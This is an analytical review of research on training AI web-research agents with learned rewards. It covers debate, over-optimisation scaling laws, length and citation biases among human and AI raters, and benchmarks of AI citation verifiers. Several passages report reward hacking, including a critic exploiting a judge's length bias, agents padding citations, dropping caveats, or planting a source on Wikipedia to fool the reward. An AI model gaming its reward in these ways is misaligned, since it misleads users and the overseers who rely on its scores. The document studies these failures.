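Nakano and colleagues suggested that debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, might reduce cherry-picking. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. A model rewarded for winning has an incentive to cite the studies its opponent left out.

The closest test of this idea is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, all of which cited sources. The adviser argued for the true answer half the time and the false one half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the 140 sessions where someone began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% ended with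 the right answer, so one-sided evidence can apparently be very persuasive. However, the researchers supplied the debaters' sources, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would find the missing evidence itself.

Training usually requires far more verdicts than people can provide, so debate also has to work with AI judges, and the results there are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates about unfamiliar science and technology raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

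Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems, with a critic free to agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense for web research too, where a critic's claim that nine other studies exist is useful only if the judge looks them up.

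*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as the training reward. A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training against an answer key reached 77.3%.

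The same paper also gives sceptics some support. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless the rules restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept critics from explaining complicated objections. None of these four experiments trained an agent to search the web for evidence on both sides, so WebGPT's remedy remains largely untested.

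### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a model optimises against a flawed score. Human raters would have had to make an enormous number of comparisons, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

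They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast true quality first improves and β how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula can't hold right at the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

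For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table applies this to a made-up reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per question | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

True quality peaks at about 150 answers in this example, then declines slowly because each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 to the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

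Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them reduced true reward less. More training data also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, gave no better true reward at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone would have made the curve flatten without turning down.

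### Best-of-64 and 12 nats

WebGPT used both methods, so we can compare how far each one moved the model. Best-of-64 moves it by at most log 64 − 63/64 ≈ 3.2 nats (KL measured with natural logarithms), and by less if some of the answers tie. Reinforcement learning on the largest WebGPT model stopped at about 12 nats, summed over a whole episode of browsing and answering. Best-of-n would need about 440,000 attempts at every question to move the model that far.

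Best-of-64 can't make any output more than 64 times as likely. If one attempt in a million contains a trick that fools the reward model, at most 64 in a million of the chosen answers will contain it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each success makes the agent more likely to try the trick again. The Wikipedia edit is the kind of trick it could make common. Best-of-n mostly exploits flaws that already turn up in ordinary answers, such as a confident tone or a well-chosen quotation, but it can exploit those quite effectively.

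A distance of 12 nats doesn't necessarily do about four times as much harm as one of 3.2. Some of the movement under reinforcement learning may be changes in phrasing that affect neither the proxy nor true quality, while a small, well-aimed change can do a lot of damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. When they compared the methods at the same proxy score, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. We also can't put both distances into one formula, because α and β differ between the methods.

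WebGPT's results don't establish whether its reward model was over-optimised. Nakano and colleagues chose to stop at 12 nats partly by having people compare answers at a couple of KL budgets, so quality may not have begun to fall at that point. Raters did prefer best-of-64, but over-optimisation is only one possible reason. Gao and colleagues mention seeing visually similar curves in WebGPT's environment, but they give no numbers.

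### Later corrections

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Beyond the point where K reaches about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimising. More data helps very slowly. Going from 16,000 comparisons, about the number behind WebGPT's reward model, to 160,000 would raise the limit by only about 11%. The logarithm of 16,000 is about 9.7, which falls between WebGPT's 3.2 and 12 nats. This is only a hint that reinforcement learning went too far, because the full formula includes an unknown factor for how well comparisons on one question carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a large reward model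 as the truth and either best-of-n or a simulation of reinforcement learning. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a model.

A more accurate judge may help less than expected. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing and then used them to train writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced worse writing models than judges that gave only a verdict. One model trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. But the results show that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a judge will work when a model is trained on its verdicts.

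All three papers share a limitation that supports the sceptic's case. The gold model stands in for a rater, so the curves show when a model stops pleasing that rater, which can happen after its answers have started to get worse. If cherry-picked references would fool the rater, they can raise the gold score too. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they left out the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. They also did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

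### Stopping early and making repairs

Defenders of learned rewards can point out that all these curves rise before they fall, so a flawed proxy can improve quality if developers don't optimize it too far. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They show that, under conditions they consider natural, virtually any objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, but that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

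It is hard to know when to stop optimising against the reward model. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy fall because they had an answer key. Open questions have no answer key, so developers training an agent on them have to pay people to compare its answers from time to time, and those people may miss the same flaws as the raters whose judgements trained the reward model.

Developers can also repair a reward as they discover its failures. They collect comparisons of the agent's latest answers, retrain the reward model and carry on. If they divide a distance d into k equal rounds, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives

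R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Over k rounds, the repairs add βd log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of rounds, to four and then eight. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

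Repairs have worked well for failures that are easy to see. Xu and colleagues noticed that their agents had stopped answering, and Shao and colleagues used changing criteria to catch reports written in Python. Cherry-picking is harder to repair because, if the new raters also find the chosen references convincing, the new reward model will learn the same mistake from their comparisons.

### What the sceptic has to show

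Hardly anyone disputes that a score will overstate quality once an agent has trained on it. The stronger claim is that training on any learned score eventually gives users worse research than less training would have. To establish this for a particular reward, a sceptic would have to show that quality falls at an amount of training developers actually use, on a measure that doesn't miss the same flaws as the raters. For example, a fall that first appears at 60,000 sampled answers per question matters little to a developer who samples 64.

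The sceptic would also have to show that the agent can reach the worst errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result depends on how common very large errors are, which can differ between rewards. An agent that can only read pages can't plant a source on Wikipedia, whatever its reward. The sceptic would also need failures to appear faster than developers can find and fix them. That seems unlikely for padded citations, which a program can count, and much more likely for missing evidence, which people notice only if they look for it.

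The word "any" is the hardest part of the claim to defend. A single learned reward that was not gamed during long training would refute the claim for agents of that ability, but not the theoretical version, which concerns "sufficiently capable" agents. A developer training an agent today needs to know at what point further training on a particular reward will make that agent's research worse, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

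## Do people and AI judges prefer more citations and longer answers?

A reward model learns whatever predicts raters' choices, which can include an answer's length or number of citations. The evidence so far suggests that general users prefer longer answers with more citations, while researchers care more about whether the citations fit. It also suggests that AI judges' preferences differ from people's and from one another's.

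A reward model can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT's published comparisons, in which raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But when the model scored sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Length is easy to detect, and the model seems to have had trouble learning subtler features.

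### How a regression separates citations from length

Longer answers usually have more citations, so a simple count of votes can't tell us which of the two attracted the raters. Researchers separate them with a regression that extends the formula behind reward models:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁ · Δlength + γ₂ · Δcitations)

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each Δ is the difference between the answers on one feature, in standard deviations. The fitting procedure finds the coefficients γ that best predict the votes. The estimate of γ₁ depends mostly on pairs that differ in length but have similar numbers of citations, and the estimate of γ₂ depends mostly on pairs of similar length with different numbers of citations.

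Suppose γ₁ is 0.3 and γ₂ is 0.2, and two equally strong models, A and B, answer a question. If A's answer is one standard deviation longer than B's, the formula gives A a 57% chance of winning. If A's answer is also one standard deviation ahead on citations, that chance rises to 62%.

The regression can only separate the effects of measured features. If careful models cite more and reason better, but nobody measures the reasoning, the estimated effect of citations includes some of the effect of better reasoning.

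### What general users prefer

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public typed their own questions into a website, read answers from two unnamed search models side by side, and could vote for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, this produced 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. The votes are noisy but not random, since experts picked the same answer as the user 68% of the time on a sample of 100, excluding ties.

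An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 58% of the time (coefficient 0.334), and one with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time (coefficient 0.209).

The more worrying result is that users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the cited pages, and labelled each page as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot, because the page was loosely related to the topic or the claim went only slightly beyond the page's content.

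Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is purely correlational. Each model did its own searching, so an answer with more citations may also rest on more research. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Models with more material also cited more sources.

Experiments give firmer evidence that citations themselves have an effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 American adults read AI-written search answers with or without references. Participants trusted the answers with references more and were more willing to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

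Having any citations may matter more than how many there are. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but trusted five no more than one. They also trusted random citations less than valid ones. Li and Aral's participants did not make this kind of distinction, perhaps because a random citation is easier to recognise as wrong than an invented one that fits the topic.

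This doesn't fit well with Search Arena, where answers typically had about six citations and those with more still tended to get more votes. Part of that effect may come from the research behind heavily cited answers rather than the citations themselves.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) re-analysed the same votes. In a regression on the full data that included both answer length and citation count, both had a significant effect on which answer users preferred. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited at least one news outlet and the user picked a winner, length still had a significant effect but citation count did not. Neither did the outlets' political leaning or their quality, as rated by fact-checkers and media-rating services.

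These null results are weaker than they sound. The subset holds about an eighth of the votes, so the analysis could easily miss a small effect. Roughly 90% or more of the news citations with a quality rating went to high-quality outlets, so users rarely had a bad outlet to reject. News also made up only 9% of all citations. Across all source types, Miroyan and colleagues found that users slightly favoured answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those citing Wikipedia. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for recent events.

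### What researchers prefer

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first raters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site has collected more than 20,000 votes. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

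Both models in each comparison worked from the same 30 passages, so neither could win by searching better. A language model also converted the answers to a uniform plain-text style. The table compares the coefficients with those from Search Arena.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
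| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

The researchers penalised bad citations about as much as they rewarded good ones, and the number of citations hardly affected their votes. A reward model trained on those votes would be much less likely to reward answers for having more citations.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked more closely at 12,249 of these comparisons. They separated the number of citations from the diversity of the sources, which they measured as

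diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, its citation count doubles and its diversity stays at 2. An answer that cites one paper eight times has a diversity of 0.

Their regression also controlled for length, source age, and how much of an answer's content was missing from the competing answer. It allowed for differences between models, subjects and question types, so that one strong model with unusual citation habits could not produce the result alone.

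One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, an effect that is only just statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5 points). One standard deviation more citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points. With diversity held fixed, a higher count mostly means citing the same papers again, so the researchers may have disliked the repetition more than the evidence.

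A second set of votes, ResearchQA, came from 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise and showed the same pattern. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, while citation count lowered it by 6.5 and mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered it by 10.1. The set had only 169 usable comparisons between the same two models, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

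### What AI judges prefer

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was built as a reward model. The table shows, in percentage points, how an answer's chance of winning on the SciArena questions changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

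| Rater | Source diversity | Citation count | Length | Content its rival lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +13.5* |
| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

All four judges liked diverse sources more than the researchers did. The three general-purpose judges also strongly preferred longer answers, but the researchers did not. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions.

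Skywork-Critic had no length preference, but it disliked additional citations more than three times as strongly as the researchers did. Training on its verdicts could push an agent to cite too little. Hou and colleagues picked it because it ranked first on a benchmark for reward models that judge answers based on retrieved documents, so a high ranking doesn't guarantee that a judge weighs citations as people do. On the smaller ResearchQA set, none of the four judges showed a significant effect of citation count.

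The judges could not open the sources. Hou and colleagues tested how they reacted to faulty references by altering one answer's reference list and leaving its text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made every judge less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years had a larger effect than future years, although a future year is an obvious error. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles left the references looking normal and reduced the answer's chance of being chosen by only 2 to 4 points, an effect that was significant for just two judges.

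AI judges also disagree with researchers quite often about which answer is better overall. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of models on 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best, OpenAI's o3, picked the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why the studies disagree

The gap may exist because experts notice bad citations and general users don't. Li and Aral's experiment gives this some support, because references raised trust more among participants with less education. But nobody has shown both groups the same pairs of answers. The SciArena raters also had training, asked different kinds of question, and saw answers without distracting formatting, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

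AI judges may also have differed from the human raters in SciArena and ResearchQA because the humans could open the cited papers, while the AI judges saw only the answers. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges tools to read the sources, but they did not test whether this would make the judges agree more with people.

The choice of controls is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive effect of citation count on SciArena, and Hou and colleagues found a negative one in votes from the same site. The raters and their access to sources were the same in both analyses, so they can't explain the change of sign. Hou and colleagues added several controls, including source diversity, and dropped ties at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

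Developers should be careful about using these controls to predict what a reward model will learn. Training uses the answers and votes without holding diversity or content fixed, so the model can still learn to reward citations because better research tends to come with them.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of training on preferences came from longer answers. They used 7-billion-parameter models and three sets of comparisons: WebGPT's, Stack's technical questions with winners decided by upvotes, and RLCD's machine-generated conversations. They sorted the answers into narrow bands of length and measured how much the reward rose within each band, since a rise there comes almost entirely from something other than length.

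They then trained a second set of models with a reward that depended only on length:

R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT's questions. The last two columns of the table show how often AI annotators preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model it started from.

| Data | Average length before and after training on the learned reward | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
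|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |

Length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, and a little under half on Stack. The 2% figure is rough because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few fell into the same length bands as the old ones. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%.

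Rewarding length reproduced nearly all of the measured benefit, but this doesn't mean that judges prefer padded answers. On WebGPT's questions, the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens per answer. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. The AI annotators may also have had a length bias.

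The experiment suggests that a fairly small reward model can learn little from the WebGPT comparisons except a preference for length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than chance. The experiment did not use OpenAI's models, so it doesn't establish that the original WebGPT improved mainly by writing more. Balancing the data worked well on Stack, where the resulting model wrote much shorter answers and the annotators preferred them to the standard model's 57% of the time.

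### Correcting for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found instead that its reward model's scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. Its method, FiMi-RM, trains a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then retrains the reward model to match people's preferences while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with that prediction.

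With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correction raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In a best-of-8 test, the corrected model chose shorter answers, averaging 125 tokens instead of 148, and their win rate, adjusted for the AI judge's own length bias, rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

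Other corrections have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older reward model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded.

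Fein and colleagues narrowed the gap in both directions without retraining the reward model. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations on padded and concise answers, and removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. Accuracy on the concise answers did not fall.

Penalising length can also create new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a strong reward model with GRPO and added a length penalty. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels in the same training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

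Hedging probably explains part of this. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Dropping such phrases therefore shortens the answer and raises its reward. A search agent under a length penalty might also shorten its answers by leaving out caveats or contrary evidence, though none of these experiments trained an agent to search.

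Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a correction for length bias published in 2025. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers on one of the two benchmarks, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt is the one that affects them.

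They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, most of which dealt with length. None reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Showing this requires optimising a model against the corrected reward, measuring whether its answers improved, and checking other features such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removed the bias or shifted it, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

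### When longer answers are better

Removing the preference for length entirely may be the wrong goal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. Search Arena's users seem to have wanted longer answers mainly where the length was useful, since the coefficient for length on simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half its overall value.

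Experts sometimes prefer longer answers too. In the ResearchQA comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, the largest effect of any feature. Researchers voting on SciArena showed no reliable preference for length in the same kind of analysis. Hou and colleagues attributed the difference to the raters, how each project collected votes and the answers being compared, but did not test these explanations.

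Fein and colleagues set a more modest standard, which is that length alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Researchers can test this in school mathematics, where they can pad a correct solution without making it wrong. But a longer answer to a research question usually makes more claims, with their own citations, and somebody has to check those before dismissing the extra length as padding.

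## Can a judge tell whether a source supports a claim?

Extra citations improve an answer only if they support its claims, but Search Arena's users hardly seemed to distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Developers who want to reward good citations therefore use AI judges. These judges catch most false claims, but many also reject a lot of good citations. The evidence that they can recognise an untrustworthy page is much weaker.

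### Four checks

A citation can fail in several ways, and each needs its own check. Suppose an agent writes that a bridge reopened in 1998 and cites a web page. The link might be dead. The page might be about a different bridge, or about the right bridge but without the year. It might also say 1998 and be wrong, because its author copied another site's mistake.

| Check | How to automate it | What can still be wrong |
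|---|---|---|
| The link works | A program requests the page | The page may have nothing to do with the claim |
| The page is on the topic | A judge compares the claim with the page | The page may contradict the claim |
| The page supports the claim | A judge looks for the specific facts | The page may be false |
| The page deserves belief | No agreed method; developers use ratings of websites or a judge's opinion | A reputable page may still be mistaken |

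Only the first check needs no judgment, and even there a failure doesn't prove that the agent invented the page. Onweller and colleagues recorded failures caused by paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and timeouts. Nor does a working link prove that the source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that most errors by STORM, an early system that writes Wikipedia-style articles, came from inaccurate paraphrases or connections not found in the sources, and few came from invented sources.

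### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues' agents write reports in Markdown, a plain-text format in which links follow fixed patterns, so a program can find the citations without using a model. The program splits the text into sentences, attaches each citation to its own sentence and to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and fetches every cited page. A judge then scores each claim and its cited page 0 or 1 for relevance and 0 or 1 for support. The support score is 0 if the page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. The researchers calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

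They tested 11 commercial and three open models. The table shows nine of the 14.

| Model | Attempts that produced a cited report | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
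| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A reward based on the first two checks would give GPT-5.4 almost full marks, even though fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

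The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each model probably answered only 30 questions. The researchers drew on 130, but every success rate is a whole multiple of one-thirtieth. Other scoring methods also give much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that the FACT evaluation framework measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

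### Why did support fall with more searching?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

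The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, by which it means percentage points, from a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Opus. More than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic at every depth.

The researchers suspect information overload: a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the way they measured support could also have produced part of the fall:

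- The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have marked any fact further down as missing. Agents that search more may cite longer documents, or details buried deeper in them.
- A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it. If deeper research leads to longer passages of analysis, the program will attach more sentences to pages that the agent never meant to cite for them.
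- The judge scores each page separately. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail on both, even if the pages support it together.

All three would leave the link and relevance scores high, which is what happened. The paper also doesn't report how many citations it scored at each depth. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14, which would leave a margin of error of about 20 points. The steady decline for Opus is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could come from confused agents or from a method that penalises long reports. Researchers could find out which by having people check a sample of citations from each depth against the full pages.

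### Testing the judges

Several of the same researchers then tested the judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They took a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to a real page on the wrong subject. Each of the resulting 624 claim-citation pairs needed one decision about relevance and one about support, for 1,248 decisions in all.

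One altered claim describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online calculus textbook. The cited page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum. A judge that only matched topics and keywords would miss the error.

Six AI models first labelled every decision, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Leung and colleagues then compared eight judges with these labels, using the F1 score, which for yes-or-no decisions becomes

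F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of good citations the judge accepts, FP the number of bad ones it accepts, and FN the number of good ones it rejects.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 for relevance | F1 for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
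| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

More expensive models were not reliably better judges. On support, the 95% confidence intervals all overlap, so Opus's lead could be due to chance.

The relevance scores are less impressive than they look. Because 79.3% of the citations were relevant, a judge that accepted everything would score 0.885, and only two of the eight judges did better. Only 18.4% of the citations were good on support, so accepting everything would score 0.31. The judges scored 0.65 to 0.75 on this harder task, which reflects real skill.

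### Same F1, different habits

F1 gives equal weight to accepting a bad citation and rejecting a good one, but the two errors affect an agent in training differently. Three other measures show which way a judge errs. The false positive rate is the share of bad citations it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good ones it rejects. Pass-rate drift is the share of all citations it accepts minus the share it should have accepted, so drift is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a strict one.

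Two hypothetical judges score the same 100 citations, 60 good and 40 bad. In training, an accepted citation adds 1 point to the reward, a rejected one subtracts 2, and a claim with no citation adds nothing.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations accepted | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Bad citations accepted | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 87.5% | 0% |
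| False negative rate | 5% | 40% |
| Pass-rate drift | +32 points | −24 points |
| Average reward for a good citation | +0.85 | −0.20 |
| Average reward for a bad citation | +0.63 | −2.00 |

An agent can raise its reward under the lenient judge by attaching almost any page to a claim, and finding a good page raises it only a little more. Under the strict judge, the agent gets a higher reward for leaving out a good citation than for including it. If the designer also penalised uncited claims, the agent might learn to make fewer claims instead.

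Leung and colleagues' figures imply a similar contrast between two real judges. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores for support, 0.671 and 0.649. Of the roughly 115 citations that did support their claims, GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 21 and GPT-OSS-120B about 54. The F1 scores therefore imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 citations that didn't support their claims, and GPT-OSS-120B only about 12.

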